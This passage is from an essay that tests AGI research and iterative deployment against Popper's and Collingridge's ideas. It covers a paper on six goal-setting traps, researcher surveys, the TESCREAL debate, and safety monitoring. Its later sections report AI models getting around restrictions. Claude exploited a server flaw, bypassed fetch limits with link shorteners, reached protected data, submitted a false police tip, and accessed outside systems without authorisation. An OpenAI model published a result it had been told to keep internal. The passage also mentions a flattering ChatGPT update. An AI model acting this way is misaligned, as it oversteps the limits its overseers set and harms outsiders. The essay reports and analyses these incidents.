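Learning from each AI system before building the next does little good if the research has the wrong aim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for their field to choose good goals. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The sixteen researchers, from universities, companies and non-profit groups, describe six "traps", or obstacles to setting worthwhile goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

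### The six traps

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's Charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The AI researcher François Chollet says we will have AGI when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was already here.

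Eryk Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, adds more examples in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, first described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, and later as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the later description would fit a calculator. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested counting any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A good trading program might pass Suleyman's test and fail Chollet's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a trap in overlooking such disputes, but they don't think the disputes are bad in themselves. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and the disagreement helps both ideas adapt to new circumstances.

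*Supercharging bad science* is the most Popperian of the six. If researchers don't specify what they are trying to build, no result can show that they have failed. The paper's example is a team that described a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether the word means that in people. Vague goals also make it easier to pass off exploratory work as a test of a hypothesis the researchers held in advance. Salvaggio compares the reasoning to concluding that bridges understand gravity because they bear weight. He adds that almost anything can count as a step closer to AGI when nobody has said what AGI is, which is the same complaint Popper made about distant ideals.

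Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a goal as purely technical although it depends on political or ethical choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Its designers had to decide that success at achieving goals is what matters, whatever the goals are, even though the formula looks neutral. Defining intelligence, like defining health, requires judging which abilities are worth having.

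The *goal lottery* takes its name from the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the luck that helped to revive deep learning in the 2010s, when chips suited to parallel processing happened to be available. A goal can also prevail by luck or because pursuing it is rewarded. The paper's main example is the Charter's emphasis on economic value, which suits a company and its investors but is a questionable guide for a science. Another is the race for top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and reputation even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. The paper also cites the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning while companies invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. This history is a good argument for backing several approaches at once. It is also a reason for critics of AGI to be cautious, because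 the experts who dismissed deep learning were also confident that they knew which goals had merit.

Researchers incur *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. The term is modelled on technical debt, which is what software engineers call shortcuts that take more work to fix later. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean, including handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and surprising people, and observes that most papers that depend on the word don't define it. Salvaggio gives the example of some experts who favour using ever more energy now in the hope that AGI will work out how to solve the climate crisis.

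*Normalized exclusion* means leaving people and disciplines out of decisions about what to build. The paper describes image-recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after its discovery in 2015. It also points to experts in medicine or finance whom AI researchers consult late or not at all, and to universities that can't afford the computing power that companies use. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although most people agree that its purpose is to transform work.

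There is good evidence that these problems exist but weaker evidence that AGI makes them worse, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples without comparing AGI research with the rest of the field. The image-recognition software was a narrow product with a specific purpose, so it is an odd example to use against generality. In Hendrix's interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), Blili-Hamelin concedes that all the problems they describe under bad science exist independently of AGI, and reports being surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful. The claim that AGI makes the problems worse is most convincing for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, where the vague term is AGI itself.

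### Three recommendations and a fallback

The paper recommends that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more people help choose them. The second recommendation would spread computing power, which now goes mostly to AGI, more evenly across other projects. The third would bring in users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data and anyone else the results affect. In the same interview, Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, gives the example of assistive technology, whose developers want to help particular people do things they find difficult and can ask those people whether it works.

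Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think a better definition would make AGI a good goal. They admit that some work on definitions avoids some of the traps, such as the "levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, modeled on the levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars. They also admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids all the traps. But they still reject AGI as a goal for three reasons. First, people like it as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the term has so much cultural baggage that even careful researchers will feed the hype, and interested parties will use it to ask for more power and money. Third, a field that pursues a technology for its own sake tends to forget the people who are supposed to benefit.

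The last reason leads the authors to concede that if researchers insist on one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This is as broad as OpenAI's mission and just as hard to check, so it fails the authors' own demand for specificity. They could answer that it is only a fallback, and that they attach a procedure of universal inclusion, open dissent and accountability to those affected. But most of the benefit would come from that procedure, which would help just as much if the goal were AGI. The fallback is therefore better than a laboratory's mission only if its supporters carry the procedure out.

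### How much of this is Popper's argument?

The call for specific goals is close to Popper's preference for fighting specific evils, but a specific goal need not address an evil. Raising a benchmark score by two points is a very specific goal, and the authors think it mostly worthless. Why large neural networks cope with unfamiliar data is a good scientific question, even though answering it may relieve nobody's suffering. Popper meant his rule for reformers, who act on people who haven't volunteered, and it would be a poor rule for choosing every experiment. It applies to AI research to the extent that developers release the results to the public.

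Popper and Blili-Hamelin's group also differ on how to handle disagreement. Popper looked for aims that people already share, whereas Blili-Hamelin's group expects conflict over nearly any goal and wants to keep it in the open. The group's demand for inclusion would improve AGI's result on the test of control, but it leaves open what a research community should do if the people it has included want incompatible things. The paper would benefit from Popper's answer, which is to start with what most obviously hurts most people.

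The paper's argument differs from Popper's most in scope. The six traps are mainly faults in how researchers think and whom they consult. A laboratory that defined AGI exactly, tested its claims rigorously and invited unions, doctors and philosophers to help set its priorities would escape most of them. If it then built AGI, Popper's objection from ignorance would apply as much as before. The paper can therefore be right about research without showing that building AGI is a utopian project, and rebutting the paper wouldn't show that it isn't one.

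### What AI researchers say they want

Salvaggio supports the argument with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey, for a report on the future of AI research, received answers from 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" took priority over "the direct pursuit of AGI" for 77 per cent, while 23 per cent preferred the direct pursuit, according to the report's wording as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

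That majority is less impressive than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on (slightly over 55 per cent took the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI), so the 77 per cent may represent far fewer than 475 people. The choice was also lopsided, since hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and many people building AGI would say they want both AGI and an acceptable balance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rests on the belief that AGI's benefits outweigh its risks if developers take suitable precautions. It also notes that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, because one could choose not to build AGI. Someone who agreed with both points could have voted with the 77 per cent.

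The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent of respondents in the same survey opposed pausing research, and 82 per cent wanted AGI under public control if private companies built it. These answers also suggest that most respondents objected more to the order of priorities and the ownership than to AGI itself.

Salvaggio's headline is based on a different result, that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But that question was about one method, and someone could doubt that scaling is enough while expecting a new method soon. The respondents also answered before the results of 2026, so their forecast is a poor guide to what AI researchers would say today.

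O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed a much larger sample of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, though fewer than 8 per cent of those invited took part. Asked in an open question what one thing worried them most about AI, 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. About 5 per cent named hype, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put at the centre of their case, while about 4 per cent named the concentration of power and 3 per cent existential risk. These researchers mostly worry about particular harms, much as Popper would have wished, and no single harm dominates. But 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, so they can't be counted as opponents of the laboratories.

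### Two earlier criticisms

The dispute over AGI as a goal began before ChatGPT. In December 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and five colleagues published the essay *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth et al., 2021). It criticises what it calls "actually existing AI", a term modelled on "actually existing socialism", which distinguishes socialism in practice from socialism in theory. The essay identifies three shared commitments in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory: to compete with people, to make machines autonomous and, as a practical consequence, to centralise decisions in an engineering elite.

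The link between autonomy and centralisation is the original part of the argument. If researchers judge a machine by what it can do without human help, they get more credit for putting resources inside the machine and less for involving other people. So a few engineers come to direct a great deal of capital. The essay's example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI developed with a staff of about 150 and, according to the authors, $1 billion from Microsoft in a single year. The authors calculate that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975.

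Popper would have liked the comparison, but it doesn't establish much. Gosplan's officials told factories across a whole economy what to produce, while OpenAI's engineers decided how to spend money on one product, which anyone could ignore. The ratio measures how much each employee controls, but not how many other people have to obey. Siddarth and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that aiming to replace people causes harm that aiming to help them would avoid. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of a long rise in American wage inequality, though they acknowledge that most of this automation didn't use what we now call AI.

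They wanted funders to support tools that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. They described this alternative as "an ecology rather than an eschatology", meaning many developing projects instead of a doctrine about the end of history. Unlike Blili-Hamelin's group, they chose not to make AGI the target of their criticism. Many of them thought the idea was too poorly defined to oppose, and feared that opposing it would make it seem more meaningful than it was.

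In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres asked how AGI had become a dominant goal. They traced it to a "bundle" of beliefs they named TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these are hopes about technology, such as enhancing human bodies or settling space, and others are communities or ethical views about how to do the most good. On DAIR's page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres connect the bundle to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, whose members hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that people who promise utopia through AGI have inherited some of that movement's attitudes, and that pursuing AGI concentrates power.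 Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, reports their advice to build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

Ozy Brennan's reply in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label identifies assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as the belief that AI will largely decide humanity's future. But the label also groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would see at once that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. That shared belief is worth knowing about, but it doesn't make them one party. According to Brennan, Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all.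 Brennan adds that Torres objects to other people's utopias while holding a utopia of Torres's own, which has no economic growth and few details.

Brennan is right about the label, since a person can worry about AI without wanting to live forever, and many people who build AI have never heard of cosmism. The argument from ancestry is weak in any case, because the origin of a goal doesn't determine how people pursue it. A transhumanist who improves hearing aids one model at a time is a piecemeal engineer, while someone with no interest in transhumanism could still try to rebuild society from a blueprint.

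Brennan's essay does not affect Gebru and Torres's engineering argument, however, which is the stronger part of their case. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat the argument under the term "generality debt". Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for use in any environment has no such conditions. Popper's engine makers knew what their engine was for, so they could test it on a bench.

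### Specific results from general models

Events in 2026 make it hard to maintain that general systems would do many things passably and few things well, as critics could reasonably suspect from 2021 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it a day later.

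Four days after the proof came out, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. Binding is an early step towards a drug, and most candidates fail later, but biologists had previously relied on specialised models to design proteins.

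Both results count against the advice to avoid general systems. Salvaggio urged policymakers to steer away from "catch-all systems", and Gebru and Torres wanted systems with a defined scope. If every laboratory had followed that advice, someone would have had to build a separate system for number theory, and few investors would have paid for one. The results count less against the sixteen-author paper, because its first recommendation concerns goals, and in both cases people used a general system to pursue very specific goals. Alpöge had a precise statement to prove and a program that would reject any faulty step. OpenAI's researchers had five named targets and a laboratory test.

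Neither case was purely the work of autonomous AI either. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, although he told readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's general models were used with specialised ones, which supplied some of the sequences and helped to choose candidates. These collaborations give limited support to the view of Siddarth and colleagues, who wanted machines to extend human cooperation.

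So generality has worked as a research strategy, at least where wrong answers are easy to detect. A proof checker or a binding test gives quick, accurate feedback, which social policy lacks, according to Econlib's essay. If a general model recommended a new way of funding schools, nobody could check the recommendation in Lean, and it might take ten years to find out that it was wrong.

It is harder to say whether the results vindicate AGI as a goal. The best argument that they do is that laboratories raised the money for these models by promising AGI, so even a confused goal can help get useful things built. Salvaggio himself observes that investment depends heavily on the promise. But nobody knows how much of the progress depended on that goal, because we can't see what the same money would have produced under a different one. Companies might have built general models anyway, since one model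 that can write code, answer questions and translate is easier to sell than three separate models. And even if the promise of AGI was necessary to get this far, that wouldn't show that researchers should keep AGI as their goal.

The proof and the proteins didn't require anything like the AGI of OpenAI's Charter. Nobody had to decide whether Claude was AGI before accepting the proof, and a model that couldn't manage an office or run a farm could have found it. To defend AGI as the goal, a laboratory would need to show that models that can replace people at most things bring benefits that models that are excellent at many things can't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists higher living standards, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation as AGI's benefits, but the models of 2026 are already deepening knowledge.

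The protein work also shows the consequences of generality debt. The developer of a specialised protein model can decide in advance which biologists may use it. A general model acquires the same skill along with hundreds of others, and the public gets them all in the same product that drafts letters. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that many dangerous capabilities are "dual use", meaning that the same skill can help or harm, and proposes to block only the harmful uses. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision about who should have the skill, and for what, until after the skill exists.

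### A bounded superintelligence?

Microsoft has said that it will build something narrower than AGI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new team at the company in November. He wants systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy, and he rejects a race to AGI. He writes that no one has given him a reassuring answer about how to control a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers, and he argues that specialised systems would be easier to contain. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would accept less than maximum capability to keep people in control.

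Suleyman's best example is medical diagnosis. He reports that Microsoft's system solved 85 per cent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most and ordered more expensive tests. Published cases differ from ordinary patients, so this is only preliminary evidence. But everyone recognises misdiagnosis as an evil, and a hospital could try such a system on one ward, compare the results and switch it off if necessary. Of the developers' proposals, this is the closest to what Popper recommended.

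The system is what Microsoft calls an orchestrator, a program that directs language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Its purpose is narrow, but it relies on models with broad abilities, much as Alpöge did. Most useful "domain-specific" AI will probably work this way, which limits how much safety a narrow purpose can provide. A hospital can restrict what the orchestrator does, but it can't control what else the underlying models can do or who else uses them.

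The rest of Suleyman's essay is less restrained. He also promises an AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help with learning, work and emotional support, a role that spans several domains. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, mentions the Microsoft chief executive's hope that global economic growth will reach 10 per cent, and calls humanist superintelligence "how we rebuild". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft, which had just renegotiated its deal with OpenAI, meant to catch up in the race to AGI. Suleyman may still be sincere, since a company can compete by selling something safer. But he admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and he offers no test for when a companion that teaches, plans and advises has become the unbounded system he says he won't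 build.

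## Does building and releasing AI in steps let mistakes be corrected?

The developers' best reply to the charge of Utopian engineering is that they already work piecemeal. They build a model, release it, see what goes wrong and use what they learn to build the next one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. If it works as described, a laboratory could pursue even an enormous ambition in the way Popper recommended.

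### The case for gradual release

In "Planning for AGI and Beyond", a post of February 2023, OpenAI proposed releasing less powerful AI systems first, because what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice and most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. Popper would have liked this admission. OpenAI would learn from running the systems in a "tight feedback loop", and gradual release would give people time to try them, governments time to write rules and the economy time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI hoped to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". It also promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of continuous deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

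One passage in the post weakens its case for building and releasing AI in steps. OpenAI thought an AGI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the transition started slowly, its final stages would probably be fast. Developers and governments would then have the least time to learn when mistakes would do the most harm. To address this, OpenAI said AGI projects would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

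OpenAI restates the case in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company says it once pictured AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Because it could only practise before such a moment, it treated GPT-2, an early language model, with more caution than the model's power warranted. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI contrasts its incremental steps with "working backward from hypothetical end states". Popper's Utopian engineer reasons backward in this way, from the ideal state to the first practical measure.

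Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He pointed out that its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post inclined OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His worry about the burden of proof matters more for Popper's method, because a reformer who waits for overwhelming evidence of a mistake will correct it late.

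*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's best example of the method, which involved a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task, whereas older safeguards checked one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed.

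Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published the latest version of the position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, 2026. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

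This is closer to Popper's approach than the 2023 post was, because the size of each step would depend on evidence from earlier steps. If confidence never grew, the limit would presumably stay where it was. But the limit applies to superintelligence, and OpenAI has never treated whether to build AGI itself as an open question. In 2023 it wrote that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Popper's piecemeal engineer starts with an open mind about how far a reform will go, while OpenAI mainly uses evidence to decide the speed and order of its steps.

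### Soares's comments

Before he published the 2023 post, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the danger that advanced AI will escape human control. Soares applauded the promise to become more cautious but rejected the central argument. He expected a sharp change in what AI could do, and he didn't think releasing weak systems first would make that change more gradual or help with problems that allow only one attempt. The argument struck him as a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more capable. He added that researchers could learn a lot by studying the internal workings of the models they already had.

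Altman wrote in the draft that gradual release would "avoid" one-shot situations, but in the published version he wrote "minimize". The change is a significant concession, since a single such situation would be enough to cause a disaster.

Soares also found the promise to change plans too vague to understand. OpenAI's actions have since made it somewhat clearer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks and introduced new safety practices. On September 1 it said it would release Astra broadly but limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI did change its plans, but it alone decided when the danger was great enough.

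### Four conditions for learning from a step

Popper's account of how a reformer learns has four conditions: the change is small, somebody can see the result, somebody can trace it to its cause, and the reformer can reverse the change. A report that Anthropic published on October 9, 2026 illustrates how AI developers can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misconduct by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that a token or a fee was supposed to protect, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Most cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in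 which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

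The change was small in that it used Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's regular models, in an internal exercise rather than a product launch. But Anthropic let the model act on live pages chosen at random, so nobody could say in advance whom a mistake might affect. A health insurance scheme has a list of members, whereas this exercise could reach anyone with a form on a website, including the police, who had not agreed to take part. To keep a step small, a developer has to limit what the model can act on as well as how capable it is.

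Anthropic did worst at seeing the result. The police learned of the false tip only when the company told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude submitted it. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. That kept detectives from wasting time on it, but also left nobody outside Anthropic with a reason to complain.

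An earlier case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident until August. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of two newer models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was therefore already using newer models before it knew about the January incident.

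Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Most institutions search far less thoroughly for their own errors. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to review them, so the company now relies partly on its models to find out what its models have done.

AI developers can trace causes more easily in some respects than Popper's reformers could. A laboratory can put a copy of the same model in nearly the same situation and change one thing, as OpenAI did in its replays, whereas a government can't rerun a year with a different health service. Anthropic could also point to specific faults. In the four cybersecurity incidents, it had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report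 (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures in the October cases.

These explanations cover the circumstances of a failure better than they cover the model's disposition to behave that way. A person blocked by a website's restriction usually stops, and nobody can yet say exactly which part of Claude's training made it carry on. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model applies what it has learned to new situations. A training run changes many abilities and habits at once, which makes it more like the redesigned state than the insurance scheme.

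Effects on society are harder still to trace. In its 2025 post, OpenAI lists social disruption, including greater inequality and shifts in dominant values, among the failures it wants to learn about. But several companies release models within weeks of each other, and schools and employers adopt them at different speeds for different reasons. If fewer graduates found work two years after a release, no company could check how many would have found work without its own model.

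Anthropic did best at reversing course. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make Claude less likely to bypass such limits. The access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Few governments can suspend a policy so completely with so little disruption. However, testing a model without live web access reveals less about how it will behave on the live internet, where customers will still use it.

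Developers can revoke a model's permissions more easily than they can undo what it has already done with them. During OpenAI's trial of its long-running model, the model published a better method for training small language models on a public site, despite instructions to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude. The leak did no harm and arguably some good, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to recall a dangerous method.

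Together, the cases support the developers' claim that they find and fix faults. But they do so after a delay, which matters more as the time between models shrinks.

### What the public can't learn from

OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual release would teach society as well as the company. Society can learn this way only if the public has access to something close to the best models. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November 2026 that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have made public. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some employees think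 the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Holding back a dangerous model is consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might one day restrict a model to trusted users, or release technologies developed by an AI rather than the AI itself. A company that released a model it couldn't control so that the public could learn from it would be treating the public as Popper's holist treats the citizens of a redesigned state.

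Withholding models undermines the claim that society is adapting in small steps. Suppose a laboratory trains five models in two years, each somewhat stronger than the last, and releases only the first and the fifth. Schools, courts and employers that had adjusted to the first model must then adjust to the fifth in one large step, without the experience of the three in between that the laboratory's engineers have. If the laboratory never releases the later models but sells the drugs and software they produce, people will be affected by models they have had no chance to examine.

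Outsiders also can't see how companies use the models they withhold. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 for tasks including coding and generating data, although the company has no plans to release it and describes it as one of many exploratory versions. Pachocki expects AI to drive more and more of its own development. If he is right, the most consequential use of a new model may be to help build its successor, and this may happen before anyone outside the company has used the new model.

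An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. This is correct, and a good reason for outsiders to inspect models during development. OpenAI's 2023 post suggested that independent review before training might become important at some point. Inspectors could restore some of the missing feedback about whether a model is safe, but they can't tell a school how its pupils will use the model.

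### Collingridge on technologies that resist correction

The British scholar David Collingridge built a theory of technology on Popper's concern with error. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

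Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, rather than try harder to predict, since they will make mistakes anyway. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he named four signs of an inflexible technology, one that fails this standard: large units, long lead times, heavy capital and dependence on special infrastructure. Each makes learning harder. If the units are large, there are few of them to learn from and each failure is costly. If they take years to build, the owners order more before they know whether the first one works. Money already spent gives people a reason to carry on, and special infrastructure is useless for anything else. Nuclear power was one of his main cases.

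An AI model, considered only as software, has few of these features once its developer has trained it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to withdraw it three days later after people complained. Replacing a fleet of reactors takes decades, so companies that keep a model on their own computers can correct it much faster than Collingridge's engineers could correct a faulty power station. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, other people can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

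Even software that runs on a company's own computers can become hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users had grown attached to it in little more than a year, and so many objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A hospital that had rebuilt its record-keeping around a particular model would have stronger reasons to object.

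The data centres on which these models run are a different matter:

| Collingridge's sign | AI data centres in 2026 | AI models as software |
|---|---|---|
| Large units | The largest in operation uses nearly as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces | One model can serve millions of people, but a developer can release it to a few hundred first |
| Long lead times | Months to years, with delays in grid connections | Months to train, and a day or so to withdraw |
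| Heavy capital | Trillions of dollars of planned investment | Costly to train, cheap to switch off |
| Special infrastructure | Power lines, cooling and advanced chips | Data centres, plus whatever customers build around the model |

Epoch AI estimated in September that the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase (reported by Asianet Newsable in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers won't build all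 of them.

AI data centres have shorter lead times than Collingridge's worst cases. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in about four months, whereas a nuclear plant often takes a decade. Data centres are also more adaptable than reactors, which can only generate power. The same chips can run a tutor, a weather forecast or a search for new drugs, so an owner who gives up on one model can use the building for another. But the owner can't easily abandon AI altogether or greatly reduce its use, because ordinary computing doesn't need so many of these chips.

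### Would the laboratories change the plan?

These figures also matter for the test of attachment. Investors who have paid for buildings on this scale need the revenue from widespread use of AI, and they will find reasons to discount bad news. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking public share sales. Anthropic has since gone public, which gives many more people a stake in its growth. Some employees who know what it would mean to release the unreleased models told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

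So far the companies have sometimes chosen caution to their own disadvantage. OpenAI slowed Astra while it was preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic has put off training its next model. Popper's dogmatic planner would have explained away the warning signs. But each company kept its goal, and changing a timetable is easier than admitting that a goal was wrong.

Competition may make it harder for the laboratories to change course than the money they have already spent does. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating such research, especially in the short term, isn't necessarily what researchers should collectively choose to do. Unlike Popper's planners, who carried on because they had come to believe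 in their blueprint, Pachocki has serious doubts about the pace and carries on partly because others would go ahead without him. Competition can make a project just as hard to stop as belief in a blueprint can, even when its leaders are open about its faults.

### Mistakes that nobody survives

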